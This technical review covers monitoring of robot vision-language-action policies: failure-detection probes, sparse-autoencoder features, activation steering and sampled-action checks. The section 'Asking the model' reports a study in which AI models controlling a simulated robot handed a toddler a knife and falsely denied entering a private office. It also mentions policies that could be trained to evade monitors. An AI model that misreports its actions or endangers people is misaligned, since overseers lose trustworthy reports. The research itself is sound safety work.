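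A bigger problem is that the label records where the arm *should* go, which in a successful rollout is also where it goes. The probe's training data included no examples of an arm reaching for the wrong bowl, and in that case the probe might well output the right one. Probes for the instructed object, such as those in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), have the same limitation when used as monitors, because the instructed object and the arm's actual target can differ. To catch a wrong target, a developer would need rollouts in which the two differ, labeled with the object the arm actually approached.

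### Learning from past failures

*SAFE* (2025) is a failure detector that learns from both successful and failed rollouts. It uses activations from the policy's last layer, just before they are converted into an action. Someone labels each rollout as a success or a failure, and every step gets its rollout's label, so steps in a failed rollout are labeled as failures even before anything has gone wrong.

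The detector comes in two versions. One uses a small two-layer network g to score each step separately, then adds up the scores:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

where e is the activation vector and σ is the sigmoid function. Training pushes this total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. The total can never fall, so if the robot drops the cup and recovers, the evidence against it stays on the books. The other version is an LSTM that outputs a score between 0 and 1, which can go back down. Both train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond per step.

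The developers wanted a detector that would work on tasks it had never seen. In simulation, they used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, and held three out of training. They also used SimplerEnv, with four tasks for each of two robots, and held out one task per robot. On a real Franka arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks. The table gives the AUROC for each test. The last column shows the best score among the alternative methods, so the method varies between rows.

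| Policy and tasks | Running total, familiar tasks | Running total, new tasks | LSTM, new tasks | Best alternative, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

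On new tasks in simulation, the running total averages 0.78, a useful but modest gain over the best single alternative, which averages 0.74. The results on the real robot are more worrying, because the AUROC drops from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones. The developers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. An AUROC of 0.64 is too low to justify stopping a robot based on the detector alone.

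The LIBERO scores use each rollout only up to the length of the shortest rollout for the same task. Without this limit, the results would have looked better, because LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds. Failed rollouts therefore always last longest, and a monitor that only counted seconds would score a perfect 1 on full rollouts.

In one of the simulated tests, *SAFE* flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The arm had barely moved, so the detector can't have been reacting to a mistake. It was probably responding to a situation in which the policy tends to fail. Such a flag could be a good reason not to start the task, but it doesn't show which behavior the policy is carrying out.

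An early alarm helps only if the rollout can still be saved. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured this for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 by restarting the policy from simulator states stored along each rollout and estimating how often it still succeeded. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested state from which the estimated chance of success is at most 10% and stays there. Before that point, a simple classifier on the raw activations separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.65. Re-encoding the activations as sparse features, most of which are zero at any moment, raised the AUROC to 0.71, but with only 95 test rollouts, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

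Rogers and colleagues then tried three alarm thresholds on the predicted probability of failure:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The middle setting catches a little over half of the failures in time and interrupts a quarter of the successful rollouts. At 20 steps per second, its typical lead time would be 8 seconds, plenty of time to stop an arm. The activations came from layer 0, averaged over the image tokens, where the language model has done little or no processing. The signal may therefore reflect what the camera shows more than anything the VLA has computed, and a separate image classifier might do as well.

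### Falling behind schedule

Failed rollouts are expensive to collect on a real robot, especially if they involve hot tea. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid the need for them by training on successful demonstrations alone. Their linear probe estimates how much of the task remains. For step t of a demonstration that lasts T steps, the target is

ζₜ = 1 − t/T

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so the labels come from the clock. While the robot runs, the monitor compares the probe's estimate, ζ̂ₜ, with the amount that should remain if the rollout takes the average time μ:

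sₜ = ζ̂ₜ − (1 − t/μ)

A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose the arm takes 20 seconds on average to deliver the tea, and the threshold is 0.2. If the arm is on schedule but freezes after 10 seconds, the estimate stays at 0.5 while the clock keeps running. The score then rises by 0.05 per second, and the alarm sounds 4 seconds after the freeze. A successful delivery that takes 26 seconds would also set off the alarm, after about 17 seconds, even with a perfect estimate. If the arm carries the tea over the person's hands at normal speed, the score stays at zero because the task is on schedule.

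Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They trained the probe on 300 demonstrations of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 rollouts, half of them failures. The probe has about 2,000 weights and takes 0.026 milliseconds per step. The table compares it with other monitors, including Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that judges progress from video. For the "steps" columns, a person marked when each failure happened, and every later step counts as failed.

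| Monitor | What it examines | Latency (ms) | AUROC, rollouts | AUROC, steps | New tasks, rollouts | New tasks, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Activations | 0.026 | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| SAFE, running total | Activations | 0.12 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| SAFE, LSTM | Activations | 0.18 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | Activations | 0.17 | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
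| FAIL-Detect, image version | Images | 7.3 | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.656 |
| FIPER, novelty part | Images | 0.25 | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 | 0.557 |
| FIPER, action part | Sampled actions | 1.1 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 | 0.800 |
| STAC | Sampled actions | 0.40 | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.482 | 0.434 |
| Robometer, progress | Video | 550 | 0.779 | 0.666 | – | – |
| Robometer, success | Video | 550 | 0.514 | 0.316 | – | – |
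| Fine-tuned Robometer, progress | Video | 550 | 0.922 | 0.830 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned Robometer, success | Video | 550 | 0.505 | 0.407 | – | – |

Bhardwaj and colleagues' headline results are AUROCs of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on a real robot. The simulation figure is for single steps, and seven of the other monitors beat it. The method looks much better at separating whole rollouts, with an AUROC of 0.909, and there it leads narrowly on new tasks. A later experiment reports 0.93 for the same probe in simulation, which matches neither figure. The whole-rollout score uses the highest value of sₜ, which tends to rise with elapsed time, so if failed rollouts lasted longer, their length may explain part of the result.

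The 0.78 is also for single steps, this time on a Franka arm with 20 rollouts of each of six tasks. It is supposed to be the average over the tasks, but the task results don't add up to it:

| Task | Progress probe | FAIL-Detect, activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking a block | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Putting a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Picking up a stacked spoon | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Moving an open candy bag | 0.92 | 0.90 |
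| Moving an open coffee bag | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Pouring coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Printed average | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Average of the six results | 0.72 | 0.76 |

A plain average across tasks reverses the order of the two monitors, though the printed averages may come from pooling the steps of all tasks. The difference comes mostly from pouring coffee beans, where the progress probe did worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that spilled beans are too small to change the activations much. Yet the probe scored 0.84 on this task when they left it out of the training data. Each task had ten failures, so these swings may be mostly due to chance.

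The progress probe doesn't detect failures especially early either. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 19% of the simulated failures by the halfway point of the rollout and 64% by the end. The LSTM version of *SAFE*, whose training data included 300 failed rollouts, detected 37% by the halfway point and 72% by the end.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 was built from, which had not been trained on robot actions. The probe on PaliGemma reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on π0.5. Training on actions helped, but most of the signal was already present in PaliGemma.

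### Naming the type of failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a probe called VLA-TuG that raises an alarm and also names the likely failure mode. It chooses from ten categories:

- wrong object
- wrong destination
- missed grasp
- dropped or displaced object
- bad placement
- failure to open or close something
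- failed button press
- no progress
- too slow
- other

The first two are also wrong-task modes. In LIBERO-X, the larger of the two simulated benchmarks, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of failures.

VLA-TuG reads one layer of the backbone, layer 18 in π0.5 or layer 16 in Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. It averages the tokens of the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM with a memory of 256 numbers takes in one vector per action chunk. Three small networks use this memory as input. The first computes the failure score, the second gives a probability for each failure mode, and the third learns to match short descriptions of what the robot is doing. The probe adds 0.12 milliseconds to a policy call that takes 54 milliseconds. Google's Gemini model labeled the mode and onset of each failure from video,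 for about one cent per failed rollout.

VLA-TuG differs from *SAFE* mainly in its training data, which leaves out everything after failure onset. Once a cup of tea has spilled, the failure is easy to recognize, and a probe trained on those steps may learn what a spill looks like instead of what precedes one. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this by changing only the labels. Their early detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages the early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging rollouts at random on their first step would score 20. On skills absent from the training data, VLA-TuG scored 39.0. Labeling every step of a failed rollout as failing, as *SAFE* does, reduced this to 21.6. The benefit was less clear on LIBERO-10, where the alternative labels did about as well with π0.5.

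| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE (LSTM), new tasks | SAFE (running total), new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
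| Real robot, new task | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

The strongest result is on new skills, a 30% improvement over the better version of *SAFE*. There is little or no advantage on new tasks that use familiar skills. The real-robot score of 25.8 is not far above that of random flagging, and the LSTM version of *SAFE* scores slightly higher if the labeled onset is moved one second later.

VLA-TuG may also succeed partly by recognizing difficult scenes. Its training labels mark even the opening steps of a failed rollout as failing. In the LIBERO-10 tests, the main camera's view was blocked in half of the rollouts to produce enough failures. A probe could learn that a blocked view usually leads to failure without learning anything about the robot's behavior.

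To score how well the probe identified failure modes, Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest categories, leaving seven in simulation and five on the real robot. They used the probe's prediction at its first alarm and averaged accuracy across the categories so that a common failure mode wouldn't dominate the result.

| Test | Correct, familiar tasks | Correct, new tasks | Guessing | Correct mode in top three, new tasks | Guessing three |
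|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 34.2% | 25.5% | 14.3% | 59.9% | 42.9% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 35.6% | 22.6% | 14.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 33.6% | 20.3% | 14.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| Real robot, new task | 54.3% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 70.4% | 60.0% |

On new simulated tasks, the probe's best accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 14.3% for always naming the most common failure mode, which scores the same as guessing here. This is the 79% improvement that Podolinsky and colleagues report, but the probe is still wrong about three times out of four. On new real-robot tasks, the improvement is 8%, or 1.7 percentage points. That gain may be luck, because the probe's accuracy on those tasks fell to 12.1%, well below guessing, when it was given the true failure onset, which should have made the task easier.

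Part of the difficulty is that VLA-TuG has to identify a failure before it happens. Versions trained on every step of failed rollouts were worse at early detection but identified the mode more accurately, reaching 29.9% on new combinations and 27.0% on new skills. This advantage disappeared when all versions had to identify the mode at the true onset, so they may have been more accurate only because they raised alarms later, when more evidence was available. Operators may therefore have to choose between an earlier alarm and a more accurate identification of the mode.

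Podolinsky and colleagues also provide statistical guarantees on VLA-TuG's error rates and demonstrate a few corrections on robots. But on an unfamiliar real task, VLA-TuG identifies the failure mode too unreliably for its answer to be used to choose what the robot should do next.

### Reading the route

Probes can identify the task phase and simple facts about objects while a robot runs, although Lu and colleagues' live test was in simulation and covered very similar tasks. VLA-TuG identified failure modes live on a real robot, but with reasonable accuracy only on familiar tasks. None of these studies tested whether a probe can detect a wrong target directly, before it counts as a failure. They also didn't test strategy modes, since none trained a probe to distinguish two valid routes to the same goal.

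A developer could test such a probe without much difficulty by running the cup-carrying policy many times, labeling each rollout left or right from its motion, and training the probe on activations from the steps before the arm reaches the jug. Comparing it with a second probe, trained only on the camera images and the gripper's position, would show whether the activations add useful information. Most of the effort would go into collecting data. If the arm went left in 2.4% of rollouts, 1,000 rollouts would provide only about 24 examples of the dangerous route.

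The probe might still fail to detect the route early in a rollout if chance decides it only when the robot reaches the jug. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that the way a robot will eventually grasp an object may also be undetectable that early.

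## Whether the decoded information drives the robot

A probe can decode information from a policy's activations whether or not the policy acts on it, because a network can carry information that has little effect on its output. For example, if someone tells a robot arm to bring the tea, a probe on the policy's activations may output "cup" while the arm is moving toward the sugar bowl.

### The instructed object and the actual target

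*Encoded but Not in Control* measures how often a robot goes for the object named in its instruction when its training favors a different one. The experimenters left each scene unchanged and replaced one noun in the instruction. For example, if the original task was to put the ketchup in a basket, the new task was to put the milk there, which was also visible and within reach. They used the ten scenes of LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, and six scenes with a real robot. Two of the four policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, were world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. The other two were VLAs.

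| Setting and policy | Went for new target | Succeeded with new target | Went for old target | Succeeded with old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
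| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In most of these attempts, the arm skillfully picked up the wrong object and put it in the basket, so a failure detector that had learned what success looks like in these scenes might not flag them.

The experimenters also trained linear probes on the two VLAs, and the probes predicted the newly instructed object almost perfectly. A monitor that reported the probes' output as the arm's target would have been wrong in about 87% of the simulated attempts with π0.5 and 99% with GR00T. The same monitor would look accurate on ordinary tasks, because the arm usually picks up the instructed object in those.

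The probes' task was easy. Their input was the average of the instruction tokens, and every instruction had the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", so only the object's name varied. The simulated data had just 60 combinations of scene and object, and the real-robot data had 36, with the same names recurring across scenes. A probe could do well by recognizing the name, perhaps even from the vectors that enter the network. A monitor already has the instruction as text, so recovering it from activations adds nothing.

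The policies do make some use of language. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene reveals less about the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern with empty instructions. It also reports that π0.5, when told *not* to do a task, did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a linear probe identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every language-capable model tested.

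*Encoded but Not in Control* reports evidence that may explain why the instruction has so little control. By one measure based on attention, instruction tokens supplied about a quarter of the input to π0.5's action tokens in LIBERO and a tenth on the real robot. In one example, the instruction was changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up. The instruction's activations clustered mainly by target before fine-tuning, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered by scene. None of this proves a cause, as the paper acknowledges, and a quarter of the input could still be enough to determine the action.

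A probe on the action tokens, where the network builds the action chunk, would be closer to the robot's behavior. But even there, the instruction can affect the tokens without changing the robot's target. The experimenters applied each network's own output step to the action tokens at intermediate layers, varying the instruction while keeping the images and noise fixed. Naming another visible object changed the actions decoded from these layers. They measured only the size of this change, in one rollout per model, and not whether the actions moved toward the new object.

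An action-token probe trained to predict the *instructed* object could therefore be wrong in the same way as the probes on the instruction. To predict the actual target, it must, like any other probe, be trained on labels for the object the arm approached. To be useful, it would have to identify even the 13% of simulated π0.5 attempts in which the arm followed the new instruction, before the motion made this obvious.

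### Changing the activations

A more direct way to find out whether a policy uses some information is to change it and see what the robot does. In *activation steering*, a programmer adds a vector to the activations while the policy runs:

x′ = x + c · d

Here x is the original activation vector, d is a direction that supposedly represents a property such as "going left", and c sets the strength. If the cup goes left more often as c increases, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, then d influences the route. The comparison needs matching starting positions and, ideally, matching noise. It also needs a check that the tea still arrives, since a large enough c can break any policy.

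A monitor doesn't strictly need a signal that causes the behavior, just as a barometer can warn of a storm without causing it. But a signal that only accompanies a behavior may stop doing so when the scene changes, as the instructed object did when the experimenters swapped the noun. A causal test helps a developer choose which activations to read, and testing the monitor on rollouts where the usual clues disagree shows whether it works.

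Grant and colleagues tested causality by recording a policy's activations during one task, then writing them over its activations in a different scene with a different instruction. Across 1,968 simulated episodes with π0.5, the actions matched the recorded task better than the current one 99.6% of the time. The effect was much weaker in two other VLAs, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real UR10e arm running π0.5, the arm followed the injected task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the injection, and injecting a random vector of equal size had the same effect only once in 48 attempts.

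When Grant and colleagues moved the target object 10–15 centimeters, the arm under injection went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. That seems too strong, because in π0.5 they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every action token, which left the policy little to compute beyond the final output step. This comes close to replaying the recorded actions, which would also miss an object that had moved. In the physical trials, they also reused the recorded run's sampling noise. Without the injection, the same policy went to the object's new position.

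Their changes to the vision-language backbone are more informative, because the action expert still has to turn the result into motion. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded on only 6% of LIBERO-Goal attempts. Replacing its backbone activations with those from properly instructed runs raised this to 80%. Editing only the activations at the instruction tokens restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. So the backbone's goal information can drive the robot when the scene alone doesn't determine the goal. In the tea example, a backbone probe is more likely to work if the training data included fetching both the cup and the sugar bowl from the same table.

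### Breaking activations into named features

Overwriting a whole layer doesn't reveal which part of it matters. Single coordinates are hard to interpret because each tends to mix several properties. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them by rebuilding each activation vector from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

x ≈ b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Each u is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of the corresponding feature at a given moment. Training needs no labels. It minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ(a₁ + … + aₘ), that keeps most strengths at zero.

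*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called MIND that is built on this idea. Its dictionary for OpenVLA has 16,384 features for a layer of 4,096 numbers, and about 50 are active in each token's vector. MIND encodes every token separately, so a feature that fires at an action token can mean something different from one that fires at an image patch.

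They name the features by a fixed rule. Before looking at any feature, they list concepts that describe the robot's state, such as "bowl grasped", or its next action, such as "gripper closing next". They can name a feature after a concept if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, the feature fires on at least 5% of the occasions when the concept is true, and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, they choose the one for which the feature fires on the largest share of occasions. The name must then meet the same thresholds on new episodes, and the feature must fire in at least five of those episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one.

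On OpenVLA, the new episodes included unseen starting positions and an unseen task. Dictionary features kept names for both states and decisions, while no individual neurons, random directions or features of an untrained copy of the network qualified for a name. But the 5% threshold is low enough that a feature can fail to fire on 95% of the occasions when its concept is true and still keep its name. If "bowl grasped" fires, the robot has probably grasped the bowl, but if it doesn't fire, that alone is weak evidence that the robot hasn't.

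Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether these features drive OpenVLA's movements. They clamped one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength throughout a rollout and measured the share of steps on which the arm made the movement the feature is named for. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, that share rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. For the other two, both for moving down, it rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%. Other features and random directions never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. The 14 tests cover seven distinct movements, because some recur in several sets of tasks.

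In π0.5, clamping had the opposite effect. Clamping the feature named for moving in one horizontal direction, +x, reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Supervised probes for the same decisions also pointed against the direction that would produce the action, so the sparse autoencoder didn't cause the reversal. Ahmed and colleagues attribute it to the way π0.5 encodes decisions.

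Flow matching suggests one possible mechanism. If y is the half-finished chunk at time τ and a is the final one, the action expert should output

velocity = (a − y) / (1 − τ)

Late in sampling, y is already close to a, so a feature that tracks y predicts the action well. But if clamping that feature acts like moving y too far toward +x, the network should compensate with a velocity toward −x. This explanation is still speculative, but it is consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that, on a real robot, over half the variance in the action expert's activations at the last sampling step was a copy of the action it was generating.

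Either way, the π0.5 features remain good predictors. The nine that Ahmed and colleagues checked against the action's gradient predicted correctly in 91–99% of their firings. A monitor could use them to predict the coming movement, but an operator who amplified one to correct the arm would push it the wrong way.

### How far the features generalize

A feature that fires only in one kitchen is of little use in another. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest fired on a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low share of general features to the earlier method, which averaged all the tokens before training the autoencoder and relied on a person to name the features.

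MIND's results are inconclusive. Depending on the set of tasks, 15–31 decision features and 13–28 state features in OpenVLA, out of a dictionary of 16,384, kept their concept labels when the robot started from unseen positions. Many of the others may also be general but track something missing from the list of concepts. The unseen task was a fairly easy test because it came from the same simulated set as the training tasks. On a real robot, 28 features kept their labels in new attempts at one familiar task, and 12 did in new attempts at another.

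In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the gripper's path to locate key events, such as grasps and releases, and picked the features whose activity changed most sharply around them. To test whether these features affected behavior, they set one at a time to zero and measured the policy's success in simulation.

| Part of the network | Success with no change | Success without an event feature | Success without a random active feature |
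|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | 94–96% | about 96% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

The event features clearly matter in OpenVLA and in π0.5's action expert. But removing them did about as much damage in other tasks as in the tasks they came from, which suggests that they support movement in general. Such features can be useless for telling modes apart, even when they are causally important.

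One of Jin and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a strategy mode. Amplifying a single feature in π0.5's action expert by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimeters higher in one task, and a different feature added 7.2 centimeters in another. The robot succeeded in all 50 attempts, so the features changed how it did the task without making it fail. They had picked one of the two features at random, so their event ranking wasn't needed to find it.

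Single features may also give an incomplete picture. Grant and colleagues found that removing one had no effect in 28–92% of the concept–task combinations they tried, probably because several features share the same information. A dictionary can also miss information the policy needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, success fell to zero or nearly zero at three of the four layers they tested, although two of those three reconstructions captured over 99% of the variance. The same replacement barely affected π0.5, but the OpenVLA result shows that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the named features include what the policy uses.

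So the share of features that generalize depends on the network, the method and the definition of "general". A developer would learn more by testing the features a monitor relies on, using the kinds of scenes that the robot will encounter but that were not in its training data.

### From an alarm to an explanation

MIND also uses its named features to detect failures. For each one, it records whether the feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the alarm goes off when it stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

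A weighted sum is easy to take apart. If zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, z̄ⱼ its average in successful rollouts and wⱼ its weight, then

score − average score = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

and each term shows how much one number contributed. Adding up the terms for each concept gives a ranking of what drove the alarm. For instance, "gripper closing next" may have been active while "gripper near the bowl" never came on. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns the record into a short note, which in this case might report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

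MIND detects failures about as well as a monitor that uses the full activations. In simulation with π0.5, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations. MIND detected 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 3%, while the full-activation monitor detected 95% with a false-alarm rate of 6%. However, this result comes from a tree-based score, which doesn't split into a simple sum. On OpenVLA, the weighted sum reached AUROCs of 0.89–1.00 on three sets of tasks, and the full activations reached 0.91–1.00.

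The alarms usually come after the failure has started. With π0.5, the typical alarm came 10 steps after onset, or half a second at 20 steps per second. With the best OpenVLA version, only 7–21% of alarms came before onset. Ahmed and colleagues see this as a sign that the monitor responds to the failure itself and not to incidental differences between rollouts. That is a fair point, but an alarm that comes after a spill has started is too late to prevent it.

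On the real robot, the weighted sum reached AUROCs of only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, with uncertainty ranges that include 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The best of several versions reached 0.84 and 0.70, but choosing the best version after scoring them all tends to inflate the result. In a task with a pot and a stove, that version caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised a false alarm in one of 8 successful runs.

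The explanations are much less reliable than the simulated alarms. For OpenVLA, they named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, while a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16. For π0.5, about a third were right, and on the stove task 3 of 8 were. Most of the explanations were wrong about what had happened, even though 85–89% of the language model's answers about the OpenVLA rollouts matched MIND's record of active features.

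Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to concepts missing from the list and, on the stove task, to lid-holding features that fired briefly even though the robot had never grasped the lid. The low threshold for naming may also contribute, because the notes describe a concept whose features don't fire as something the policy "did not represent". On the real robot, ordinary linear probes could decode every concept on the list almost perfectly, including those for which no feature had kept its name. When a concept's features don't fire, the dictionary may therefore just have missed the concept. An operator who reads in a note that the arm never grasped the cup should check the camera before sending the arm back for it.

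### Asking the model

Some robots run on general-purpose models that can answer questions, so an operator could ask what the robot is doing or has just done. The answer is another readout of the model's internal state. It can be wrong because the model has represented its surroundings incorrectly, or because the answer conflicts with information the model has represented correctly. The reasoning text that some driving models produce can be wrong for the same reasons.

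Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found examples of both. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written scenarios. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their environment, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

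Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. They do show that a model's good answers about a hypothetical robot are poor evidence of how honestly it will report on a real one. None of the studies in this section trained a policy to evade its monitor. Such training could make probes, sparse features and self-reports all less reliable.

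A robot's position log can show whether it entered an office, without relying on the model's answer. No such record exists for the object an arm is about to reach for, so operators would be most tempted to ask the model about the target, and that answer would be the hardest to check. An operator could test the answers by asking for the target early in each rollout and comparing the answer with the object the arm later picks up.

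## Comparing sampled actions to detect commitment and switching

Sampled action chunks avoid the main weakness of probes, because the chunk the policy outputs is what the robot is about to do. The robot executes only one chunk at a time, but a monitor can sample many more from the same observation and compare them.

### What repeated samples reveal

Suppose the arm carrying the tea has almost reached the jug. The monitor runs the policy 32 times on the current observation, with new noise each time. It converts each action chunk into the path the hand would follow, ignoring the elbow's position, and groups similar paths. If 20 paths bend left and 12 bend right, the monitor estimates that the policy chooses left 62.5% of the time and right 37.5%.

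*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) uses a suitable grouping method to look for modes in demonstrations. It compresses each chunk to two numbers, fits a smooth density to them, and moves samples uphill until they reach a peak. Samples that reach the same peak form one group, and the group's share is the fraction of samples in it. Demonstrations rarely pass through the same state twice, so the method has to correct for differences between neighboring states. A monitor doesn't have this problem because it can query the policy repeatedly at one observation.

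The shares are estimates. If the true share is 50%, an estimate from 32 samples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Small samples can miss rare modes entirely. If 2.4% of chunks go left, there is a 46% chance that none of the 32 samples will. With 256 samples, that chance falls to 0.2%.

When the monitor repeats this at every policy call, the share of samples on each side shows when the policy commits. The policy is still undecided while both sides are common, and once every sample goes right, it has committed, at least for the length of a chunk. A chunk of 16 actions at 20 per second lasts only 0.8 seconds. The chunk chosen for execution already shows the arm's next move, so the extra samples mainly help estimate the risk that the following chunk will switch sides.

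Some policies may let a monitor detect an upcoming decision with less computation than comparing sampled actions. Jia and colleagues built a policy with a small network that adds more randomness at decision points. A monitor could read the amount of randomness directly from that network, though they didn't test this use.

How widely the samples spread is a poor measure of danger. If nobody is sitting at the table, half the samples may pass 10 centimeters to the left of the jug's center and half 10 centimeters to the right, and either route is fine despite the large spread. The arm can also make a mistake when the spread is close to zero. This happens if the instruction is to bring the tea and all 32 samples reach for the sugar bowl along nearly the same path, or if a person is sitting on the left and every sample takes the cup over their hands. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative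 Robot Policies* (2025), whose monitor FIPER scores the entropy of sampled chunks, also points out that a policy can generate very different actions for one observation in a successful rollout.

### Sentinel

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a failure detector that examines how the samples change from one call to the next. The paper divides failures into two kinds, each with its own detector. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing course, and in a progress failure, it behaves consistently but doesn't complete the task.

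The detector for erratic failures is STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. Suppose a chunk contains 16 actions and the robot executes eight before calling the policy again. The last eight actions of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one then cover the same period. STAC draws a batch of chunks at each call and measures the distance between the two batches over that period. One of the distances that Agia and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

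D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

Here a and a′ are samples from the old batch, b and b′ are samples from the new one, and E is an average over pairs. The similarity k is 1 for identical samples and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, and β sets how quickly k falls.

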